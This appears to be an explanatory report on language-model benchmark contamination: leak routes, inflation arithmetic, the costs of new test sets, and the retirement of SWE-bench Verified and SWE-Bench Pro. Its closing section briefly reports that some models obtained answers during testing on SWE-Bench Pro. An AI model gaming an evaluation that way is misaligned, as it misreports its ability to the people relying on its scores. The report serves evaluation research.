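# Building new language-model benchmarks or salvaging leaked ones: costs, durability and guarantees

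## Leaked benchmarks and the clean score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best known, has thousands of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and those scores influence which models people buy, study and build on.

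A benchmark score is informative only if the model was not trained on the questions. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the public web, where most benchmarks are also published. Contamination, or a leak, occurs when test questions, their answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score overstates its ability. Evaluators can write new questions, or they can keep the old ones and try to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak.

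Leakage varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which have had general training but haven't yet been tuned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers, in one case reproducing a typo from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it together with the reference answer. By that count, 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had leaked to ERNIE, but nothing from some other benchmarks had. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

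### How test questions reach the training data

Developers first pretrain a model on text gathered in bulk, largely by crawling the web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples. Test questions can enter at either stage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways: crawlers collect the files that a benchmark's creators published, blog posts and teaching materials repeat its questions in altered form, fine-tuning sets include benchmark-like questions and answers, and some developers add test questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

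Benchmark questions can end up in training data even when developers filter for them, as the Olmo team does for its model Olmo 3. The team also publishes the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched it and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of the fine-tuning sets. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since corrected the error.

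Evaluators can also leak a benchmark by sending its questions to a provider that trains on users' conversations. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on what users typed, but not on data sent through its API. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

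In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak: exact copies of test questions, rewordings with the same meaning, and material from the same distribution, such as other questions from the same benchmark. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions plus a small set of benchmark questions, each repeated three times, and trained a second version on general instructions alone for comparison. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, exact copies raised accuracy from 29% to 98%, rewordings from 25% to 97%, and other questions from the same benchmark from 27% to 86%. On MMLU, exact copies and rewordings each added 44 points, but same-distribution questions added only 7. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so training on some of its questions may help less with others.

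Rewordings matter in practice because the usual filters miss most of them. One task in MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, is to flatten a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into a single list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job with different code and a different description. They call such pairs semantic duplicates. They tested published filtering methods on the duplicates they had found, and each method removed at most 6.5% of them. Many of these duplicates probably have nothing to do with the benchmark, since programmers flatten lists every day, so it is unclear which ones should count as leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts only the test examples themselves, and uses a separate word, "benchmaxxing", for training on similar material to raise a particular score.

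### The clean score and the inflation formula

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the evaluator's position to that of an examiner with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. The examiner cannot tell them apart by their marks. What the examiner would like to have is the clean score: the score the same model would have had if the test had not leaked into its training. (Answers that a model finds during the test itself, for instance by searching the web, are a separate problem and one of five routes in Angulo and colleagues' classification.)

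The clean score is a counterfactual, the score a model would have received if it had been trained without the test questions. Researchers can estimate it experimentally by training two otherwise identical models, one with the test questions (the contaminated model) and one without them (the clean model). The inflation is the observed score minus the clean score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that in ordinary use the developer has only the contaminated model. Even a clean model gives a slightly noisy estimate, because training involves chance. The paired models that Wei and colleagues studied sometimes disagreed on questions that were in neither model's training data.

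The arithmetic of inflation is simple. If a leak changes the model's answers only on the leaked questions, the rest of the test contributes equally to the observed score and the clean score, and cancels out. What remains is

*inflation = leaked share × (accuracy on the leaked questions − clean accuracy on those same questions)*

Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions (20%) have leaked. Without the leak, a model would get 50% of both the leaked and the unleaked questions right. With the leak, it gets 95% of the leaked questions right. It therefore answers 400 of the 800 unleaked questions and 190 of the 200 leaked ones correctly, for a total of 590. The observed score is 59%, the clean score is 50%, and the inflation is 0.20 × (95 − 50) = 9 points.

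An evaluator who sees only the 59% cannot work out the clean score, even with the exact list of the 200 leaked questions. With that list, the evaluator can see that the model gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the rest. If the leaked questions were easy, and the model would have got 85% of them right without the leak, the clean score is 57% and the inflation is only 2 points. If they were hard, and it would have got 20% right, the clean score is 44% and the inflation is 15 points. The evaluator would see the same numbers in both cases.

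Dropping the leaked questions and scoring the rest gives 50% whichever case is true. Wei and colleagues note that this method recovers the clean score if questions leaked at random, but not if their difficulty affected how likely they were to leak. There is some reason to expect that difficulty matters, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

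The formula also leaves out any help that leaked questions give with unleaked ones. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Wei and colleagues regard such spillover as part of what the model has learned and do not correct for it. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization, because accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. If the clean score is the score the model would have had without the leak, spillover counts as inflation, and the formula underestimates the total inflation.

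In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) define contamination by its effect on scores rather than by what was in the training data. They count a model as contaminated if it does much better on a benchmark than its performance on a similar reference benchmark predicts. They estimate the expected score from reference models believed to be less contaminated. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models' results imply that it should score 37% on the original, which is harder, but it scores 72%, so the estimated effect is 35 points. The definition also covers a developer who never trains on the test but picks the version of a model that scores best on it from among many. If the reference models are also contaminated, the estimated effect will tend to be too low.

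### Detecting a leak, and why detection is not enough

Most research on contamination has been about detecting it. In the oldest method, text overlap, the developer searches the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020. The method requires access to the training data, which few developers give, and it misses paraphrased test questions.

Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation instead. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a GSM8K problem that contains the phrase "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model given only "Jerica is" completes the phrase exactly, it has very likely trained on the benchmark. Membership inference is the general name for guessing from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a text was in its training data. A common version, Min-K%, averages the probabilities the model assigns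 to a passage's least likely words and flags the passage if the average is high.

Such methods do little better than chance on single passages from pretraining data. One passage among billions has little effect on the model, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as seen, since a text the model never saw may overlap heavily with one it did. Evidence pooled over a whole dataset is much stronger. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have the model predict selected words of a document twice, once with extracts from similar documents in front and once without. The extracts tend to help with unfamiliar text and to disrupt the recall of memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952,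 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.599 for Min-K%. The unseen datasets all came from after the models' training, so differences in period or topic may explain part of the result.

A benchmark's creators can make leaks easier to detect by planting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce it has trained on at least one such document. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical-physics calculations, includes one in each question. The practice spread from BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark, but developers have not filtered consistently. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduce the BIG-bench string. Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by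 canary, and a Google employee argues in the comments that this method is stronger. A reproduced canary is weak evidence that a model trained on the questions, because people also paste the string into blog posts about evaluation.

Even a perfect detector of leaked test questions would not measure how much the leak inflated a model's score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. Correctly detecting that the test set was in the training data would not have distinguished the inflated scores from those that had barely changed. In *LeakScale*, Singh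 (2026) explains that measuring the causal effect of exposure to a question requires knowing how the model would have performed without it, which evidence of exposure usually does not show.

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need that measurement. A leak that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original and reworded versions of four benchmarks, and the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). But those models were from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek on HumanEval suggests that newer models may not be equally contaminated.

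### Building and salvaging

A salvage method keeps a leaked benchmark and tries to recover the clean score. Some methods reword the questions, some interfere with the model's recall while it answers, and others adjust the score afterwards. The best argument for salvage is continuity, because a benchmark that has been in use for years has results for hundreds of models, and a corrected score can go on the same scale. Chai and colleagues object to deleting leaked questions because the shortened test is no longer comparable with the one in earlier work. Salvage also saves the labour of rebuilding a test that may leak into the next model anyway, as Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in support of their own method in *LNE-Blocking*. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024) propose a rewording method in *Clean-Eval*, but concede that the most effective solution is a newly labelled dataset for each new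 model, which they reject because of the time and labour it takes.

A new test set consists of questions that people have written, collected or generated so that the models under test have not seen them. If the questions really are new to the model, the observed score is the clean score for that test. The evaluator does not have to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak, and so does not need a detector, a reference model or an assumption about how hard the leaked questions were. The drawback is that every older model in the comparison must take the new test too.

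It is harder to guarantee that the questions stay new. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that detection methods find past contamination but cannot certify that a test will remain clean. Some evaluators therefore keep their test set private and run it themselves or under controlled access. The MedPhysBench team generates its 1,200 test questions from a secret key and runs the test for developers on request. If the questions leak, the team can generate a fresh set from a new key.

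## What it costs to build a new test set

A new test question can cost from a fraction of a cent to several hundred dollars, depending mainly on how much of the work people do. The cheapest questions come from templates or language models, and the most expensive come from specialists who write and check them.

### Expert-written questions

GPQA is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Sun, Wang and colleagues report in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) that it cost more than $120,000 to make, or about $268 a question.

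David Rein, GPQA's lead author, breaks the sum down in a post on an NYU blog. The project paid experts almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took roughly 30 minutes to write. Two other experts then spent 15 minutes each answering it, and three non-experts spent 20 minutes each trying it. That makes two hours per question, a quarter of it for writing, which comes to $200 at $100 an hour. Bonuses, and questions that the team paid for but did not keep, probably account for most of the other $68. The total does not include Rein's own salary.

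Even this much checking left errors. Across all the questions the team collected, the expert checkers chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the checker admitted to a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, so as many as 26% of the questions may have been faulty. The team therefore selected a "diamond" subset, the part that evaluators mostly use, which has only questions that both checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. Rein thinks that giving experts much more time per question could push the cost of such a dataset towards seven figures. Recruitment is also a limit, because the people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and few of them want extra work.

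People who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, competed for prizes instead of earning wages. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That is $200 per public question, but at most 550 questions won money. The other contributors worked for co-authorship of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the $500,000 does not cover reviewers, staff or the cost of running models.

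Much of the labour in HLE went into questions that were never published. Contributors tested each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed, though one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions reached human review, and 2,500 were included in the public set, one for every 28 attempts. In the first round of review, each question received one to three reviews, which the organisers expected to take three to five minutes each. On those figures, the first round took between 650 and 3,250 hours.

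Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so the organisers had to find many wrong answers later. They invited the public to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They also ran two audits of 200 questions each. They estimate that experts still disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions.

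Many benchmarks of 2026 test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. These tasks take longer to write and check than exam questions:

- For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), 20 finance professionals spent over 1,500 hours on 321 tasks, nearly five hours each. They dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidates and repaired 96 of the tasks they kept.
- *ASI-Bench* (2026) has only 60 research tasks, but its organisers assigned more than 1,100 reviews over five rounds, over 18 for every task in the final set.
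- The team behind *OfficeTown* (2026) engaged 71 experts. Its records cover 1,051 candidate tasks, of which 406 survived.
- FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, took over 40 hours per task from the maintainers of software projects, according to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026).

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reduces the work of writing tasks by asking professionals to upload projects they have already finished, which originally took them days or weeks. Engineers must then turn each project into a task that a computer can run and score. After that, a committee still has to check that the reference answer is right and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too loose.

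Few of these teams publish a total in dollars. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the cost of GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. For each occupation, it multiplies 30 tasks by five reviews of 109 minutes each and by the average wage, for a total of $566,296 across all occupations, or about $430 a task. The researchers who made the estimate have low-to-medium confidence in it and think it is probably too low.

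### Collecting recent material

Evaluators can avoid most of the writing by using questions that other people have recently written for their own purposes. LiveCodeBench collects problems from three programming-contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and records when each one appeared. Evaluators then score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Human competitors have already attempted the problems, which also saves the benchmark's maintainers much of the checking. However, the maintainers can test only what the contests test, and if the contests get harder, the benchmark does too.

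LiveBench applies the same idea to more subjects, with questions drawn from recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. A program can check the answer to every question, so no person or model has to grade responses. Its creators planned to add and update questions every month, which requires someone to find new sources, turn them into questions and check the answers each time. Sun and colleagues count LiveBench and LiveCodeBench among the new benchmarks that work against contamination but need significant human effort for labelling and maintenance.

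AntiLeak-Bench removes most of that effort by building questions from facts that have changed. A program compares older and newer versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and picks out entries that changed after a model's cutoff, such as a footballer's club. It then fills in a question template and attaches a Wikipedia passage that supports the new answer. The team can rerun the program for any later cutoff without hiring annotators. But the questions cover only facts of this kind, so they test whether a model can find and combine recent information in a text, and would be a poor replacement for a mathematics or programming test.

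Test tasks can also come from ordinary use of AI. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* started from records of people programming with an AI assistant. Models turned 338 suitable episodes into 242 finished tasks in 44 hours of parallel processing. Each task took an average of 18 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of model input, including those used on rejected candidates.

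The material does not have to be recent if the evaluator alters it and keeps it secret. Microsoft researchers built MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU, from multiple-choice questions on the public web. Since a model may have trained on the original pages, the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options and replaced some options with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions for developers to practise on and kept another 10,000 private for testing. Apart from running the private test, this work is done only once. But the protection depends on the rewording and the secrecy, because the dates of the original pages do not guarantee that a model hasn't seen them.

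### Templates

A template is a question with blanks for names and numbers, plus a rule for computing the answer. For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. People have to write the templates and set limits on the numbers so that, for example, a count of animals is always a whole number. After that, new versions cost almost nothing. GSM-Plus has eight variations of every GSM8K test problem. Some only change the numbers, while others change the operation, add irrelevant details or leave out something the solver needs.

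The savings are large when models write the templates too. *A2RBench* (2026), a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles, cost $0.19 for each original puzzle and half a cent for each variation. The paper estimates $8 to $12 for a GSM8K problem and $25 to $50 for a hand-designed puzzle from ARC, an older abstract-reasoning test.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, use templates for research-level mathematics. The process has five steps:

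1. They collect recent papers and look for theorems that give a definite, computable result.
2. A model turns each theorem into a template, with a list of permitted values for each blank.
3. Another model writes a Python program that picks values and computes the exact answer.
4. The system runs the program and discards problems that fail its checks or closely resemble a question in a public benchmark.
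5. The team removes problems that five leading models all solve, and experts work through a random sample of 100 by hand.

One of the theorems concerns a graph built from all the ways of reordering *n* objects, where *n* is prime. The graph's "energy", a quantity computed from its connections, is 2^(n−1) × (n−1)!. The program sets *n* = 181, which gives an answer with hundreds of digits that no model could have memorised from the paper. Ma and colleagues report that model calls cost under $10 per problem. The experts' results matched the program's answers on 98 of the 100 sampled problems.

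The same example shows the weakness of templates. Changing the numbers protects against a memorised answer, but a model that has learned the formula can answer the question for any *n*, whether it worked the formula out or saw it in training. Ma and colleagues published their templates and programs along with the questions, so a developer could train a model on as many versions as they liked.

### Questions written by models

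Models can also write questions without a fixed template. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, FLAME, in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. An expert chooses textbooks and spends a few hours organising their chapters into a list of skills. One model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reads a chapter and writes a chain of reasoning steps, each using a concept from that chapter. It then writes a question whose solution follows those steps. A second model (Claude Opus 4.6) checks the steps, the answer and the wrong options, and sends faulty questions back for repair. Starting from the solution makes checking easier because the second model can follow an existing argument instead of solving the problem itself.

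FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515. Domain experts then spent 118 hours checking a sample of about 290. In the random part of the sample, they found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine-learning questions and none among 102 finance questions. For two benchmarks written by people, Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% (GSM8K) and 6.5% (MMLU).

The human checking cost far more than the generation. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, 118 hours would come to $11,800, more than twenty times the $515. To check every question at the same pace, the experts would need about 750 hours, or some $75,000. That is around $40 a question, which is still much cheaper than GPQA, but it is no longer a matter of cents. Published costs for model-written tests usually leave this part out:

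| Test set | Items | Reported cost | Cost per item | Left out of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | $566,296 (estimate) | about $430 | probably an underestimate | *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* |
| GPQA | 448 | over $120,000 | about $268 | lead author's salary | Sun and colleagues |
| HLE | 2,500 | $500,000 in prizes | $200 | reviewers, staff, model calls | Phan and colleagues |
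| DRBench Pro | 144 | $1,611 | about $11 | discarded cases | *DRBench Pro* (2026) |
| EternalMath | not totalled | not totalled | under $10 | expert audit | Ma and colleagues |
| FinInteract | 173 | about $54 | $0.31 | human spot checks | *FinInteract* (2026) |
| FLAME | 1,854 | $515 | about $0.28 | 118 hours of expert inspection | Islam and colleagues |

Even the costs of model calls are not all comparable. The FinInteract figure, for a test of ambiguous questions about company filings, includes the roughly nine in ten passages that the model tried and rejected. The DRBench Pro figure, for a test of long research reports, covers only the fifth of the material that the team kept. If the rest cost money at the same rate, the total was about $8,000.

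Rein has a more basic objection to cheap questions. Scraping data or having models write the questions often makes it easier for experts to agree on the answers, but he thinks it can badly damage validity, meaning whether the test measures what its creators care about. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* reports generating at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations for under $1,000, but acknowledges that GDPval may be the better test because of the quality of its data. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of FLAME's questions is limited by the abilities of the models that write and check them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both were also among the models tested, so if a question rests on a mistake that both make, the system would mark the wrong answer as correct and give both models credit for it.

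### Scoring the prediction of new text

A test set can do without questions altogether. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well a model predicts newly published text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a standard compression method, arithmetic coding, can use those probabilities to store a text in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original size:

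*compression rate = 100 × (sum of −log₂ of each token's probability) ÷ (8 × number of bytes in the text)*

Lower is better. If a 1,000-byte article (8,000 bits) takes 480 bits, the compression rate is 6%.

For each new edition, Tan and colleagues collect recent fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Programs remove damaged text and near-duplicates, and cut each sample to a length that all the models can handle. Nobody writes questions or answers. The July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, and the team ran 80 models on it. Running a model takes little compute because it only reads the text and does not generate any.

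Compression of new text does not directly measure whether a model can do anything useful. Tan and colleagues found that models with better compression of technical text also tended to score higher on MMLU (rank correlation −0.88). But larger models do better on both, so this does not show that compression can separate two models of the same size. The method also works only for base models, since compression does not capture the instruction-following ability that later training adds. And new text may still have been in the training data, either because it repeats older text or because the developer's stated cutoff is wrong.

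### Recurring costs and comparability

Most of these budgets are for a single version. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker estimates that models reach the top of most benchmarks within months, and that very good benchmarks last a year or two. Evaluators would then have to replace tests even if no questions leaked. A set like GPQA that lasted two years would cost about $60,000 a year, and the next one might cost more because the questions would have to be harder. With template and generation systems, by contrast, most of the effort goes into building the system, and each new edition then costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of any expert checks.

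The refreshed benchmarks also differ in who must do the ongoing work. LiveBench requires work from its maintainers every month. LiveCodeBench depends on contest sites to keep publishing problems and on maintainers to collect them. Tan and colleagues say they must refresh their texts regularly but do not commit to an interval. The HLE organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version with regular updates and new questions from the public, and reviewed thousands of late submissions by hand.

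Every refresh also makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Suppose model A scored 60% on last year's version of a benchmark, and a newer model B scores 66% on this year's. If the new questions are easier, A might have scored 68% on them, which would make B the worse model. The evaluator can find out only by running A again on the new version.

Rerunning a multiple-choice test is cheap, but running agents is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks for one public leaderboard cost $40,000. That covered 21,730 attempts at tasks, at $1.84 each. One pass through DRBench Pro's 144 cases cost $261 with Claude Opus 5 and $307 with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research. At Claude Opus 5's price, testing six models costs almost as much as generating the questions did. Some old models cannot be rerun because their developers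 have withdrawn them.

Sun and colleagues describe how changed questions can drift, becoming too hard or too easy or starting to test a different skill. Filtering against current models makes drift almost certain. The HLE organisers rejected questions that models such as GPT-4o and o1 could answer, and acknowledge that low scores are partly a result of this design. A new edition filtered against the models of 2026 would be harder, and an unchanged model would probably score lower on it. The filter can also distort comparisons within one edition. On HLE's text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, which was not part of the filter, scored 13.4%. Some of that gap may exist because the organisers had removed the questions that o1 could answer.

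Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing new questions to match the difficulty of the old ones. GSM1k, for example, was written to match GSM8K. Evaluators can also reuse some questions in the next edition to put both editions on the same scale, but this works only if the shared questions are equally hard for old and new models. Newer models are more likely to have trained on the shared questions, because those have been public the longest. If they have, their scores on those questions will be too high, and the evaluator will conclude that the rest of the new edition is harder than it is.

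## How long new and private test sets stay clean

A new test set is worth its cost only if it lasts. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of how it built the test set SWE-bench Verified and why it stopped using the set eighteen months later.

### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request for one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects' programmers had already resolved all of these reports. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The project's tests, which the model does not see, then grade the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken.

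Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different but equally good one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that was ignoring one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning about the setting's removal, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

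To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one of them rated 2 or 3 or flagged for another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had mostly removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

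The screening did not address contamination. OpenAI warned at the release that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because all of them came from public GitHub pages. The benchmark may therefore never have been clean, even though developers found it useful for the next eighteen months.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two separate problems with the benchmark.

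One was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description left open, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The fault rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. But the 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most 84%, and the leading models had almost reached that.

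The other problem was contamination, which OpenAI first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

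OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could change its approach over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had been given the official fix, another model checked that it had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the task description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Gemini wrote out details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier.

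These examples prove that the models had trained on some of the tasks, or on the GitHub pages behind them. OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores, but it found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, partly because of the faulty tests. For example, if a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that has memorized the official fix will pass, while one that has never seen the fix will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 tasks, but its page on *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

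### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted it for its public dashboard and describes it in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI probed models for memorised SWE-Bench Pro tasks as before and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete official fix.

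The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported flaws in the tasks themselves, based on an audit of 100 chosen at random. In many of them, the tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One task's tests came from a version of the software in which the feature was wrong, so a correct solution would fail.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

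In the audit, OpenAI blamed faulty tasks and did not mention leakage, but the scores are consistent with both. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, and a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark (587 tasks) must be passing at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the 105 passes would then be on tasks that the engineers considered too strict, too vague or misleading. The model may have guessed from the surrounding code what the tests required, or it may have memorised the solutions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that developers had already seen signs of memorisation. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 had a footnote about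 evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic said on its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the tasks.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had by then replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that the problems were vetted by human experts and come from private code, which lowers the risk of contamination. Even so, models do worse on MaxxBench, a set of altered DeepSWE tasks, than on the originals.

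### Five routes for the answers

Keeping SWE-bench Verified secret would not have kept it clean, because the bug reports and their fixes were on GitHub before anyone made a benchmark out of them. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination with this problem in mind. They distinguish five routes by which answers reach a model, and order them so that each can stay open after an evaluator has closed the one before:

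| What reaches the model | What closes the route | Why the previous remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, in any form | Keeping the questions private; removing them from training data | – |
| The document behind the question | Checking where the material has appeared; asking questions that combine several sources | The document is public even if the question is private |
| The later outcome | Asking about matters that were still open at the training cutoff | The source documents are older than the outcome |
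| The question pattern | Altering the questions, or generating new ones, without changing the skill they test | The question is new but its template is old |
| The answer, during the test | Isolating the test and reviewing the model's transcripts | The answer does not come from training |

Keeping a test set private keeps its questions out of training data, but models may still have trained on sources that contain the answers. Suppose a hospital writes a private test of clinical genetics from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene caused which disease, and the hospital will mistake that recall for diagnostic skill. If the hospital instead tests whether models can predict a gene's role from older evidence, researchers may have discovered the answer since, and a model with a later training cutoff can then recall it rather than predict it.

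Recent material, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect, can close the third route but leaves the fourth open. A new word problem may follow the same pattern as thousands of old ones, and a model that has learned the pattern can fail when someone changes the names or adds an irrelevant detail. Finally, a model can obtain answers during the test. Artificial Analysis found some models doing this on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

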